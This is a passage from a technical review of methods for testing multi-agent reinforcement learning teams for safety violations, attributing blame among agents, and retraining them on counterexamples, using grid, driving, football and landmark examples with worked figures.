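In the second row the lander is tilted but still high enough for the rule not to apply. In the third it is upright and close to the ground, as it should be before landing, yet the sum is far below zero. The sum never misses a violation, since two negative numbers always have a negative sum. But minimising it pushes the search towards low heights whatever the angle. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta normalise the variables when they optimise predicates jointly, but this does not solve the problem. With both variables rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the second row still has a sum of −0.28.

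In their work on teams, Gangopadhyay and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum and maximum rules, but the order of the calculation still matters. Suppose a lander has an angle of −0.8 at height 9 and is upright at height 1. Taking the larger term at each moment gives 4 and then 0.5, so the margin of the run is 0.5 and the rule holds. Taking each term's lowest value over the run first gives −4 and −0.3. The larger is −0.3, which is a false violation because the two values come from different moments. The platoon's global specification, that cars at safe distances must be moving, is also an "if" rule, so the same mistake is possible there.

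### Fuzzing for crashes

Bayesian optimisation also assumes that the margin changes smoothly with the start, a limitation both studies acknowledge. Collisions can break this assumption, because starting a car in a slightly different place may determine whether it passes in front of another car or hits it.

Fuzzing, a technique from software testing, does not require smoothness. A fuzzer changes a known input at random, runs the program, and keeps the new input if the result looks promising. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) adapts this to trained agents. It needs a simulator that can start from a chosen state, and it records the states that follow and the return, without access to the policy network. It changes only the starting state, because changing a state in the middle of a run could create a sequence that would never occur.

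MDPFuzz first samples a pool of starts and estimates how sensitive the agent is at each one. It shifts the start slightly, runs the agent again, and divides the change in return by the size of the shift. If a shift of 0.5 lowers the return from 30 to 24, the sensitivity is 12. MDPFuzz then repeatedly picks a start from the pool, favouring sensitive ones, adds random noise to it, checks that the new start is valid, and runs the agent. If the agent crashes, MDPFuzz records the new start as a failure. Otherwise, it adds the new start to the pool if the return was lower than before or the sequence of states was unlike earlier ones.

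To judge whether a sequence is new, MDPFuzz estimates its probability density from the sequences seen so far. The next state depends only on the present one, so the tool needs two densities, one for single states and one for pairs of consecutive states:

p(s₀, …, s_M) = p(s₀) · Π p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ).

The tool treats a sequence as new if its estimated density is low. In Pang and colleagues' illustration, a sequence has a density of 0.008, below the threshold of 0.01, so the tool keeps it and updates its estimates. The update raises the sequence's density to 0.048, and similar sequences no longer count as new. In their driving task, calculating the density takes 0.25 seconds, while comparing a sequence with 1,000 stored ones takes 54 seconds.

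Pang and colleagues ran the tool for 12 hours on each of five systems and averaged three runs:

| System | Tests | Crashes | Tests per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, reinforcement learning | 3,477 | 162 | 21 |
| Driving, imitation learning | 3,167 | 88 | 36 |
| Two-legged walker | 6,602 | 124 | 53 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 161,543 | 136 | 1,190 |
| Team of three agents | 531,200 | 81 | 6,582 |

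The team of agents had to reach a set of landmarks without colliding. A crash meant a collision between agents, so these 81 failures violate a mutual safety specification. Finding a crash also took by far the most tests for this team. Its simulator was fast enough to run half a million tests in 12 hours, but the same number would have taken more than two months in the driving simulator.

Looking for new sequences helped the search find more crashes. On the aircraft task, a version guided only by low returns found hardly any new crashes after the first four hours and soon ran out of starting points to try. The full version found 37 more in the remaining eight hours.

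MDPFuzz checks for real crashes but uses the return to guide its search, so users can define other failures only if they also lower the reward. The search can miss failures like that of the lunar lander that landed in the wrong place with a return above 200. The safety margin would be a better guide for a specification that covers such failures.

Pang and colleagues repaired only the aircraft networks, not the team. They labelled the moments before crashes by hand with the best action, added ordinary flight data, and trained the networks further on the mixture. A new 12-hour search found 29 crashes, down from 139, while the average return on 3,000 ordinary starts barely changed, from 30.73 to 30.74. This is encouraging evidence for using search results in retraining, but the networks learned from labelled examples and controlled only one aircraft.

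The choice of search also affects which failures are available for retraining. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents a testing tool that attaches to the two standard simulator functions, which reset the environment and advance it by a step. The paper uses the tool to run three searches on the same lunar lander policy, varying only the initial sideways and vertical forces. An evolutionary search and a simplified MDPFuzz found particular clusters of failures, while random testing showed that the policy was especially unsafe when the initial force pushed the craft downwards and to the right. Retraining on the results of one search could therefore leave failures that another would have found. The tool also works with multiple agents, but the two demonstrations, a Connect Four player tested against different opening moves and a group of agents collecting food, are small and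 did not test a safety specification.

### Comparing a team with weaker ones

No policy can succeed from some starting positions, such as the ant's irrecoverable states. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) avoids wasting effort on these by searching for positions where another policy does better than the one being tested. The method was tested on TiZero, a simulated football team whose ten outfield players share one policy network. TiZero had trained for 45 days and was the strongest system for the full game.

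MADRID maximises regret, which is the best possible policy's result minus that of the policy under test. The best policy is unknown, so MADRID uses 51 reference policies instead: 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three scripted players. A result is 1 if the side being assessed scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if neither happens. From a given position, MADRID plays a reference policy against TiZero, then TiZero against itself, and subtracts the second result from the first. If the reference policy scores but neither side scores when TiZero plays itself, the estimated regret is 1. MADRID averages four repetitions because the game is partly random.

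To find a variety of failures, MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells. For each cell and reference policy, it stores the highest-regret arrangement of players and ball found with the ball in that cell. At every iteration it takes a stored arrangement, moves the players and ball slightly at random, and measures the regret again. The new arrangement replaces the one stored for its cell if its regret is higher. This worked better than drawing new arrangements at random each time.

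On purely random positions, the estimated regret was slightly below zero, so TiZero did at least as well as the reference policies and would have seemed robust if tested only this way. In the positions that MADRID found, the reference policies scored against TiZero about 70 per cent of the time within 128 steps, whereas a game normally lasts 3,000. TiZero's players passed to teammates who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into their own goal. They also sprinted all the time, which left them unable to stop an opponent who walked past them with the ball.

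MADRID needs a set of reference policies and a simulator that can start from any arrangement of players. It is also slow, taking about 8.5 days to run 5,000 iterations. It doesn't need smooth margins or access to the network's internal values. However, the failures it detects are lost goals, and it found the offside passes only because they deprived TiZero of chances to score. To find avoidable collisions in a platoon, an engineer would have to replace goals with the safety margin and compare the platoon with other driving policies.

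The reference policies also limit the estimate. If none of them can handle a position that a better policy could, the estimated regret is low and the failure goes unnoticed. The estimate can be too high as well, because four repetitions leave some noise and a method that always keeps the highest score will keep some positions that scored high by luck.

### Disagreement between agents

In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross and colleagues propose DisQ, a method for deciding whether a start is worth simulating. It applies to agents trained by Q-learning. Each agent's network estimates the return from each possible action, called the action's Q-value, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. Agents that share a reward should expect about the same return from the same situation. If one agent expects 100 and another expects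 20, at least one is wrong, and they may be about to act on incompatible plans.

DisQ takes each agent's highest Q-value at the start and adds up the differences between all pairs of agents. If three agents' highest Q-values are 100, 90 and 20, the total is 10 + 80 + 70 = 160. A start has a Q-value gap if its total exceeds a threshold. Gross and colleagues estimate this threshold from 25 episodes so that about a tenth of random starts exceed it, and then simulate only starts with a gap. Checking a start takes one calculation per agent and no simulation.

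They added DisQ to random testing and to a genetic search, which combines and alters the starts that gave the lowest returns. For four of their 16 comparisons, the table gives the share of simulated episodes that failed.

| Task | Networks | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker guides listener | separate | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Two agents cover landmarks | separate | 5.0% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
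| Three agents cover landmarks | shared | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
| Knight and wizard fight zombies | shared | 5.2% | 4.6% | 5.7% | 5.2% |

In the first task, the genetic search with DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000. DisQ improved the results in most comparisons, but it made both searches worse in the third row. It made no significant difference in the zombie game, because the agents' starting positions had almost no effect on the outcome.

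In these experiments, an episode fails if its return is in roughly the lowest 5 per cent of those from random testing, so even a perfectly safe team fails in about one episode in 20. In the landmark task, Gross and colleagues found that agents with a shared network collided in 22.1 per cent of failed episodes and 15.9 per cent of the others. With separate networks, the figures were 47.6 and 21.7 per cent. Since the other episodes are about 19 times as numerous, roughly nine in ten episodes with a collision did not count as failures. The experiments therefore show that DisQ can find low rewards efficiently, but give little evidence of how well it finds violations of a safety specification. An engineer could replace the definition of failure with a safety margin without changing how DisQ selects starts, but would then need to measure DisQ's performance again.

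Many failures also begin without disagreement. With two agents covering landmarks, the agents disagreed at the start of only 22.3 per cent of failures when they had separate networks, and 16.3 per cent when they shared one. DisQ would skip the rest. With separate networks, the agents began to disagree later in the episode in another 59.5 per cent of failures, so checking during the run could find more, but would require simulating it. With a shared network, the agents never disagreed in 73.8 per cent of failures. DisQ also depends on the agents' estimates being reasonably accurate. For a shared network that had trained for only a tenth of the full period, random testing with DisQ found failures in 2.7 per cent of episodes, about half the rate without it.

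DisQ does not fit MAPPO, the algorithm used to refine teams. Gross and colleagues point out that MAPPO's agents usually share one critic, which estimates the value of the whole state rather than of each agent's actions, so there is no disagreement to measure. Gangopadhyay and colleagues' local critic could give different values for different agents, but their agents also have individual rewards, so there is no reason to expect those values to agree.

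### What an empty search shows

If a search finds no violation, the strength of the evidence depends on how the runs were chosen. Independent random runs support a statistical bound on the violation rate. After 200 such runs without a violation, an engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1.5 per cent for starts drawn from the same distribution. Lowering the bound to 0.01 per cent takes about 30,000 runs without a violation.

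The same bound does not apply to Bayesian optimisation, because each run depends on the results of earlier ones. Gangopadhyay and colleagues tested their refined walking robots with 200 further runs and found only positive margins. Since the same kind of search had found 156 violations in the original policy, this is good evidence that the failures it tends to find had become much rarer. They present it as a demonstration that refinement introduced no new counterexamples, but that conclusion is too strong given the six uncertain conditions. Testing every combination of just three values for each condition would take 729 runs, and could still miss a narrow region of failures between those values.

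A search that finds no violations also leaves everything outside its settings untested. All of these methods vary the start of a run, so they can miss failures that occur only when something disturbs the team later. An adversary trained to cause failures might exploit those. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that MDPFuzz cannot find every crash.

In *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) combine search with model checking to try to make a finding of no violations more informative for single agents. They build a small graph of the policy's behaviour from recorded trajectories and check it with Storm. If Storm finds no violation, they search from the states with the highest estimated risk, because the recordings may lack the trajectories that lead to failure. They measure how familiar each state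 is by how closely five networks trained on the recordings agree, and the search alters familiar states to move into less explored ones.

Le and colleagues also offer a probabilistic guarantee about the violations that remain undetected. The guarantee assumes that the graph includes everything the policy can reach, but they warn that a graph built from limited recordings may omit critical transitions. Their search also records a violation when a learned risk estimate passes a threshold, which can happen before any unsafe event occurs. An engineer would have to continue each of these runs in the simulator to see whether it breaks the specification.

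## Working out which agent caused a violation

A counterexample records what every agent did before a violation, but not whose action should change. Suppose cars A, B and C drive in a line. At step 1, A brakes hard although the road ahead is clear. At step 2, B brakes hard to avoid hitting A, while C drives on and then runs into B. C broke the rule against collisions, but it reacted too late to a danger A had created. B was right to brake, and penalising it for that could make it hit A next time.

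There are reasons to correct both A and C. Without correction, A will endanger any car that follows it, and C will crash again when the car ahead has a good reason to brake. The Q-value gap is not enough to decide which agents to correct, because it shows that agents disagree but not which of them is wrong.

### Replaying a failure with different actions

The most direct way to test whether an agent caused a violation is to return the simulator to a recorded moment, change that agent's action and run it again. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, built a firefighting simulator for this purpose. It saves the state of the random number generator along with the fire and the agents, so that chance events are the same in both runs and don't account for any difference between them.

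The result also depends on what the other agents do after the change. If A drives on at step 1 and the others follow their trained policies, nobody brakes and nobody crashes, which puts the whole blame on A. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, assume instead that every agent acts as safely as possible after the step under examination. They take each recorded step in turn, let some agents switch to their safest action, and calculate the probability of a violation. For the three cars, the figures might be:

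| Step | Recorded actions | Collision probability | Safer action | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A brakes, B and C drive on | 0.4 | A drives on | 0 |
| 2 | B brakes, C drives on | 1.0 | C brakes | 0.4 |

A's change removes 0.4 and C's removes 0.6, so their "degrees of responsibility" are 40 and 60 per cent, and B's is zero. When the agents' changes interact, Niu and colleagues use the Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could switch to safe actions. C gets the larger share because careful driving after A's mistake could still have prevented most crashes. But this team does not drive carefully, and correcting A alone would have prevented the crash.

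The calculation needs a model of how likely each joint action is to lead to each state, and the number of groups to examine doubles with every added agent. To save time, Niu and colleagues can first discard agents that could not have lowered the risk on their own. That shortcut could miss a failure that only two agents together could prevent, such as a package that falls unless both robots lift. They used the method to explain three kinds of real road crash, recreated in a driving simulator, but did not retrain any policies.

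### Effects through agents and through the environment

Changing A's action affects the outcome partly by changing what B and C do. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, separate this from the effect on the environment. Let y be the recorded outcome and y_a the expected outcome after changing one action. They add a third quantity, y_I, which is the expected outcome if all agents later behave as they would after the change, while the original action stays in place. The total effect is then

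y_a − y = (y_I − y) − (y_I − y_a).

The first bracket is the effect through the agents. The second bracket, the "reverse state-specific effect", is how much the outcome would rise or fall if the change did not reach the environment.

The three cars show why the second bracket is needed. A safe run scores 1 and a crash scores 0. If A brakes but B and C behave as if it had not, B hits A, so the effect through the agents is 0. Measuring the other part by letting A drive on while B and C repeat their recorded actions also gives 0, because C hits B. The two effects add up to 0, even though there would have been no crash if A had driven on. The formula gives the correct total, 0 − (0 − 1) = 1, by counting the whole interaction between the cars as an effect through the environment. The split should therefore not be read as a measure of how much B and C's reactions mattered.

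Triantafyllou and colleagues give a numerical example from a sepsis treatment simulator, in which an AI recommends treatments and a clinician may override them. In one failed treatment, a different choice by the clinician at step 10 would have had a 0.82 probability of success. Of this, 0.374 came through the later decisions of the clinician and the AI, and 0.446 through the patient's condition. They use the Shapley value to divide the 0.374 between the clinician and the AI. They suggest that the clinician should bear 73.5 per cent of the blame for the original choice if the clinician could not have predicted the AI's responses.

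The method requires a causal model that includes the chance influences behind each event. Recorded data alone cannot identify this model, because several models may fit the same data but give different predictions of what would have happened otherwise. Triantafyllou and colleagues choose between them by assuming noise monotonicity, a particular relation between chance and outcomes, and acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice. In their experiments, they explain outcomes but do no retraining.

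### Tracing a failure to the first agent

*Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shefin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a gradient-based method that needs neither replays nor a causal model. The first step is to find the agent whose policy becomes unstable earliest. The method takes the negative logarithm of the probability of an agent's preferred action, shifts the agent's observation slightly, and compares the new value with a straight-line prediction from the gradient. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.50, the value rises from 0.11 to 0.69. If the gradient predicted 0.12, the error is 0.57. A large error means a small change in the observation can sharply change the agent's behaviour. The method flags an agent when its error leaves the range measured in normal runs.

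The first agent flagged may be failing because of another agent. In one run with five agents, an attacker interfered with agent 3 from step 5 to step 8, but the method flagged agent 1 first, at step 7. A second stage therefore works backwards from the flagged agent, using a critic that takes every agent's action as input. The critic's first derivative measures how strongly one agent's action affects another's estimated return, and its second derivative shows whether larger deviations have a disproportionately large effect. Over the steps just before the flag, the method adds up each teammate's abnormal errors, counting only steps with this amplifying effect. It then moves to the teammate with the highest total and repeats the process until it finds no further source. In this run, it traced the failure from agent 1 to agent 3.

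| Task | Training algorithm | First flag correct | Correct after tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents cover landmarks | MADDPG | 95.7% | 98.6% |
| Three agents cover landmarks | HATRPO | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Five agents cover landmarks | MADDPG | 88.1% | 92.8% |
| Five agents cover landmarks | HATRPO | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| StarCraft II, three against three | MADDPG | 84.0% | 88.2% |
| StarCraft II, three against three | HATRPO | 94.8% | 98.3% |

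These accuracies are high, but most counterexamples pose a harder problem. Shefin and colleagues caused each failure by making one agent take its worst action, and their method assumes that a failure has a single source. When a team fails from an unfamiliar start, there may be several. The first stage could also miss a policy that is confidently wrong. If A brakes on a clear road with a probability near 1, and small changes in its observation don't change that probability, its error stays near zero.

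The second stage depends on the critic's derivatives, and a critic can predict returns well while giving inaccurate estimates for individual actions. Moghaddasi tested four critics that explained about 90 per cent of the variation in the team's return, though their design differed from that of the critics used by Shefin and colleagues. Their estimates of the credit due to individual actions were 9 to 42 times as large as the credit measured by replay. Shefin and colleagues did check their influence measure by attacking the same agent at moments of high and low estimated influence. The high-influence attack caused longer instability in 54.5 to 82.4 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They did not use the results to retrain a team.

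### Using responsibility during training

*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) uses attribution in training. Its cars join a motorway from a ramp, among simulated human drivers. Two cars may brake together because one is reacting to the other or because both are approaching the same congestion. To distinguish these cases, CARGO estimates the cars' shared context from recent observations and actions. It then predicts one car's next action given what another car actually did, and compares this with the average prediction over all the actions the other car could have taken. If the difference and the confidence in it are both high enough, CARGO records a link between the two cars.

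A second learned model generates eight possible futures for each action a car could take, and the action's risk is the average predicted safety cost of the worst two. To measure a car's responsibility, CARGO compares the risk of its actual action with the average risk under a safer version of its policy. The safer policy multiplies each action's probability by e^(−risk) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a car is equally likely to accelerate, with a risk of 3, or slow down, with a risk of 1. The safer policy accelerates with probability 0.12 and has an average risk of 1.24, so the car's responsibility is 1.76 if it accelerated and 0 if it slowed down. Risks to linked cars also count, weighted by the confidence in each link.

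Each training update starts with a small policy change that raises the reward, which includes a bonus for helping other cars. If the predicted safety costs are within their limits, the algorithm accepts the change. If not, it searches for the closest policy that meets the limits and reduces each car's risk by an amount that grows with that car's responsibility. It drops the risk-reduction requirement if no policy can satisfy it, and keeps the old policy if the limits cannot be met.

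Teng and colleagues compared CARGO with seven baselines, including MAPPO, a version of actor-critic training with safety measures, and a conventional predictive controller. They also tested a variant of CARGO that gives every car equal responsibility. An episode succeeds if all the ramp cars merge without a collision.

| Traffic | Method | Success | Crashes | Mean speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
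| Light | CARGO | 88.0% | 2.0% | 24.9 |
| Light | Equal responsibility | 59.3% | 7.0% | 16.2 |
| Light | MAPPO | 78.7% | 10.7% | 23.2 |
| Medium | CARGO | 50.7% | 2.7% | 22.8 |
| Medium | Equal responsibility | 49.7% | 5.3% | 16.7 |
| Medium | MAPPO | 48.3% | 13.3% | 21.4 |
| Heavy | CARGO | 31.0% | 4.7% | 22.0 |
| Heavy | Equal responsibility | 13.0% | 6.7% | 13.9 |
| Heavy | MAPPO | 12.3% | 11.0% | 18.7 |

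CARGO matched or beat every baseline on both success rate and crash rate at every traffic density. In heavy traffic, the highest baseline success rate was 18.7 per cent and the lowest baseline crash rate was 10.7 per cent.

The comparison with equal responsibility isolates the effect of attribution, which is largest on task performance. In heavy traffic, attribution more than doubled the success rate and raised the mean speed by 58 per cent. The crash rate fell by only two percentage points, less than the standard deviation of 2.9 points across CARGO's three training runs. The reduction in crashes in light traffic, from 7.0 to 2.0 per cent, is more convincing. Equal responsibility seems to have made all the cars slow down, including those that posed little danger.

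CARGO learns its own models from training data, so it needs no replayable simulator or ready-made causal model, but errors in those models can lead it to blame the wrong agent. Teng and colleagues tested whether it could identify causal links between three cars, where A influenced B and B influenced C. When each follower copied the car ahead 20 per cent of the time, CARGO reported false links in at most 1 per cent of cases. When followers copied 10 per cent of the time, it reported a false link from A to C in 68 per cent of cases. They give no comparable accuracy figures for the responsibility scores. CARGO applies attribution throughout training, so the experiments don't show how well it would work for repairing a finished policy with stored counterexamples.

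### Correcting the team without assigning fault

Methods that update one shared network for the whole team, such as that of Gangopadhyay and colleagues, imply that engineers can correct agents jointly without deciding which was at fault. One argument for this is that the critic already separates causes from reactions. Suppose it estimates a return of 10 before agent A brakes and 2 afterwards, agent B then responds, and the run ends with a return of 2. A's braking has an advantage of −8 and B's response has an advantage of 0, so training discourages A's mistake and leaves B's response alone. This requires no causal model and avoids the errors that a separate attribution step could introduce.

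However, the critic's estimates must be accurate in dangerous states that it has rarely encountered. Agents that act simultaneously and share a reward also all get the same advantage, because the same estimate is subtracted from the same return. Moghaddasi compared a shared reward with individual credit measured by replaying one step. All the agents shared one policy network in both cases. Individual credit reduced the burn score, a measure of how much of the map burned and for how long, from 26.6 to 20.9 per cent. The experiment had no safety specification, so this is evidence about task reward.

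*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) tests a way of dividing blame among agents under safety specifications. It penalizes the team whenever its safety margin falls to a new low below zero. If the margins in a run are 1, −1, −0.5 and −3, the penalties are 0, 1, 0 and 2. Each penalty is divided in proportion to how sensitive the margin is to each agent's action, calculated using gradients through the simulator. With sensitivities of 6, 3 and 1, the agents receive 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the penalty. The calculation ignores the direction of an agent's influence, so an agent steering a package away from an obstacle can receive as large a share as one pushing it closer.

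In the main task, three agents push a package around obstacles to a goal. The table compares these shares with the most successful of four variants that divide charges equally. Every policy in the table uses one network for all three agents.

| Obstacles | Division of charges | Reached goal | No violation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No charges, reward only | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| 1 | Equal | 8.4% | 75.3% | 5.6% |
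| 1 | By sensitivity | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |
| 3 | No charges, reward only | 17.9% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| 3 | Equal | 1.7% | 70.8% | 0.6% |
| 3 | By sensitivity | 13.1% | 17.4% | 3.5% |

With one obstacle, dividing charges equally and dividing them by sensitivity both prevented most violations, but equal shares nearly stopped the team from doing its job. Fault therefore still mattered even though the agents shared a network. With three obstacles, dividing charges by sensitivity still helped the team reach the goal, but violations occurred in 83 per cent of episodes, compared with 29 per cent for equal shares. As with CARGO, these policies learned from scratch, so the results bear only indirectly on retraining.

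Equal shares did about as well as dividing by sensitivity in another of Zheng and colleagues' tasks, where six districts control how many vehicles enter a shared city centre. The team with equal shares completed 78.6 per cent as many trips as a team trained only for reward, and the centre was over its vehicle limit for 0.5 per cent as long. With division by sensitivity, the figures were 71.4 and 0.3 per cent. Identifying the district at fault probably matters less here because all the districts feed the same centre, and the remedy for each is to admit fewer vehicles. But equal shares were not reliable. When Zheng and colleagues changed only the rule for adjusting the weight of the safety charges, the centre was over its limit for as long as it had been with no charges.

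## Retraining a team on its own violations

Gangopadhyay and colleagues repair a team without first deciding which agent was at fault. They train a second policy on the counterexamples, then use it to correct the network that all the agents share. If a violation remains, a second stage of training teaches the agents to stop somewhere safe. The first stage adapts a method that Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta published for single agents in 2021.

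### The update for a single agent

The 2021 method starts by finding the saddle point of each counterexample, the first state where the network's action breaks the specification. It then trains a new network, the sub-policy, from the states that lead up to that point. The sub-policy's reward is the task reward plus β × φ, so a deeper violation lowers the reward more. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021), in *Supplement for Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, set β to 10, so a margin of −0.3 subtracts 3 from the reward. They also give the sub-policy a learning rate ten times that of the original policy.

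The repair works the same way however the counterexamples are found, but the search method determines how many there are to train on. In 200 runs, random testing found an average of 2 failures for the pendulum and 1.7 for the lunar lander, while Bayesian optimisation found 80 and 41. The counts were much closer for the two-legged walker, at 36 for random testing and 41 for Bayesian optimisation. The random testing counts are in the supplement but not the main paper.

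The sub-policy is a poor replacement for the original policy because it was trained only on failures. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta considered using it as a runtime shield in selected states. They decided against this because the original policy would never learn a more rewarding way to avoid the danger, and because industrial users dislike abrupt changes to an optimised policy.

Instead, they adjust the original policy's weights. The sub-policy supplies actions for the failing situations, and the update keeps only those from trajectories that satisfy the specification throughout. For each action a in state s, it puts the ratio

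r = π_old(a | s) / π_sub(a | s)

into PPO's clipped objective, with the advantage fixed at 1.

As in ordinary PPO, this ratio divides an action's probability under the policy in training by its probability under the policy that supplied the action. Here the sub-policy supplies the actions, and the policy in training is called the "old" one. The ratio looks inverted next to the one that Schulman and colleagues use, which divides the new policy's probability by the old one's, mostly because of these names. An ordinary update starts with a ratio of exactly 1 because the two policies are identical at first, but in a repair the ratio starts far from 1 wherever the sub-policy has learned to act differently.

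Suppose the old policy brakes with probability 0.1 and the sub-policy with probability 0.8. The ratio is 0.125, and raising the old policy's probability improves the objective until the ratio reaches 1.2, at a probability of 0.96. In an ordinary PPO update, the objective would stop improving at a probability of 0.12. Clipping therefore limits how far the repaired policy can overshoot the sub-policy, but does not keep it close to the original. The repaired policy stays close to the original only if the updates are few and have little effect outside the failing situations.

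Discarding the unsafe actions is essential. In the other 20 per cent of cases the sub-policy drives on, with a ratio of 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. The average ratio over all its actions is 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 1. That average stays at 1 however the old policy changes, because the old policy's probabilities always add up to 1. So if every action counted with an advantage of 1 and there were no clipping, training could not improve the objective.

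Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta print the weights of a tiny network before and after a repair. The agent starts from tile (0,0) or (1,0), and its original route from (1,0) crosses a forbidden tile. After the repair, it steps up to (0,0) first. Of the 32 printed weights, eight changed by 0.04 to 0.06, and the rest by less than 0.002. Three of the eight multiply the first coordinate, which distinguishes the two starts. These three weights also affect decisions on every other tile in the lower row, so even a small change to them affects more than one state.

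### Why this fails in a team

Gangopadhyay and colleagues give two reasons why the 2021 update does not carry over to teams. One is that training a team to stop breaking one rule can make it break another. They illustrate this on the small grid with the burning tile, where agents A1 and A2 head for the same goal and must not collide. The table gives each position as a row, counted from the top, and a column. In both alternatives for A2, the agent continues by the shortest route that looks safe.

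| Step | A1 | A2, original | A2, up at once | A2, waits first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1,0) | (2,1) | (2,1) | (2,1) |
| 1 | (1,1) | (2,2), fire | (1,1), collision | (2,1) |
| 2 | (1,2) | (2,3) | (1,2), collision | (1,1) |
| 3 | (1,3) | (1,3), collision | (1,3), collision | (1,2) |
| 4 | (0,3) | (0,3), collision | (0,3), collision | (1,3) |
| 5 | (0,4), goal | (0,4), goal | (0,4), goal | (0,3) |
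| 6 | (0,4) | | | (0,4), goal |

A sub-policy penalised only for entering the fire could move A2 up immediately, onto the tile A1 is entering. Waiting one step avoids both the fire and the collision. The original trajectory also puts the agents on the same tile from step 3, although Gangopadhyay and colleagues discuss only the fire. During refinement they assign each trajectory to a single specification, even if it breaks several. The collision rule has to exempt the goal tile, because both agents are meant to finish there.

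The other reason is that the agents share a network. With the advantage fixed at 1, every retained action of every agent has equal weight in the update to that network. If only the rear car in a platoon needs to brake earlier, the update still trains the other two just as strongly to imitate the sub-policy's cruising, which it learned from a limited set of bad starts. Each agent must then also respond to teammates whose behaviour has just changed.

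Even with a single agent, correcting violations can change the policy's actions in many other situations. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of repairing a controller for a car that follows another. The controller divides the possible gaps and speeds into cells and assigns one action to each. Supervised fine-tuning on counterexamples changed 96.9 per cent of the cells, even though the training data included safe examples to limit side effects. A method that patches selected cells changed only 8.2 per cent. Both repaired controllers passed verification, so most of the changes from fine-tuning were probably unnecessary for safety. The corresponding figure for fine-tuning a conventional neural network was 47.8 per cent.

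### Three classes of counterexample

Gangopadhyay and colleagues also extended the method to cases where the agents cannot reach the goal safely, which the 2021 version did not handle. They distinguish three classes:

| Class | What the agents can still do | Example in the grid | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Reach the goal safely by another route | A2 starts at (2,1) | First stage |
| Type 2 | Reach a safe place, but not the goal | A1 starts at (4,0) | Second stage |
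| Irrecoverable | Nothing, because the start is already unsafe | An agent starts in the fire at (2,2) | Flagged |

The algorithm first treats every counterexample as Type 1, then treats any that the first stage fails to correct as Type 2. It does not work out in advance whether a safe route exists, so a team could learn to stop short of its goal because the first stage trained too briefly to find one.

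### The first stage: finding a safe route

The first stage trains a sub-policy and its critic from random weights. Each run begins at the start of a counterexample. The 2021 version began just before the saddle point, while *VESPA* (2026), a method for single agents, fine-tunes from whole regions identified by reachability analysis. After every action, the algorithm checks the local, mutual and global specifications. If the new state breaks any of them, the reward becomes

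R + β(φ − t),

where R is the task reward, t is the time step and φ is the sum of the margins of all the broken rules. Because every broken rule counts, an agent gains nothing by swapping one violation for another of the same size.

The published formulas add up the margins of all the specifications, so the positive margins of those that hold could cancel a violation. If a robot's body angle has a margin of −0.5 and its distance from a neighbour has a margin of 4, the sum is 3.5, and the "penalty" at step 1 would be a bonus of 2.5β. The sum must therefore include only violated specifications, as the paper's text describes.

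The grid's collision rule has a different problem. Its margin is the distance between the agents, which is never negative, so a collision would not trigger the penalty. Requiring a distance of at least one tile gives a collision a margin of −1. With this correction and β set to 1, A2's three routes compare as follows:

| A2's route | Task reward | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the fire | 4 | −11 | −7 |
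| Up at once | 6 | −14 | −8 |
| Wait, then up | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The fire has a margin of −1 and A2 reaches it at step 1, which gives a penalty of 2. The collisions at steps 3 and 4 add penalties of 4 and 5, for a total of 11. The task reward alone favours going up at once, but with the penalties the sub-policy learns to wait. The repair does not lower A2's task reward here, because the safe route earns as much as the original one.

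Subtracting t increases the penalty for the same violation at each later step, and in long episodes t can far outweigh the margin. At step 200, the penalty is 201β for a gap one metre too short and 203β for a gap three metres too short. If a crash ends the episode, an agent that cannot avoid crashing is also penalised less for crashing early. In the formula, β can vary with the time step, which could offset these effects, and Gangopadhyay and colleagues derive a minimum value for it.

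The algorithm then updates the original network, using the sub-policy's actions for each counterexample. It measures each action's advantage against the estimate of the sub-policy's critic. The ratio from 2021 becomes

λ = [π_old(a | s) / π_sub(a | s)] × A,

where A is the advantage for the agent concerned. If this λ went directly into the clipped objective, which already contains the advantage, A would count twice. Presumably it should count once, as in ordinary PPO. The update takes place only if the sub-policy's actions for that counterexample have a positive advantage, and it also trains the original critic.

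Suppose the sub-policy's critic estimates a return of 0 for A2's starting state. Waiting has an advantage of 4, so the update makes it more likely. The algorithm skips the other two routes because their advantages are negative. An agent whose actions made little difference has an advantage near zero and hardly affects the weights, whereas the 2021 update would have applied at full strength to all its actions. This reduces unnecessary changes to the shared network, but a necessary correction for one agent can still change what the others do.

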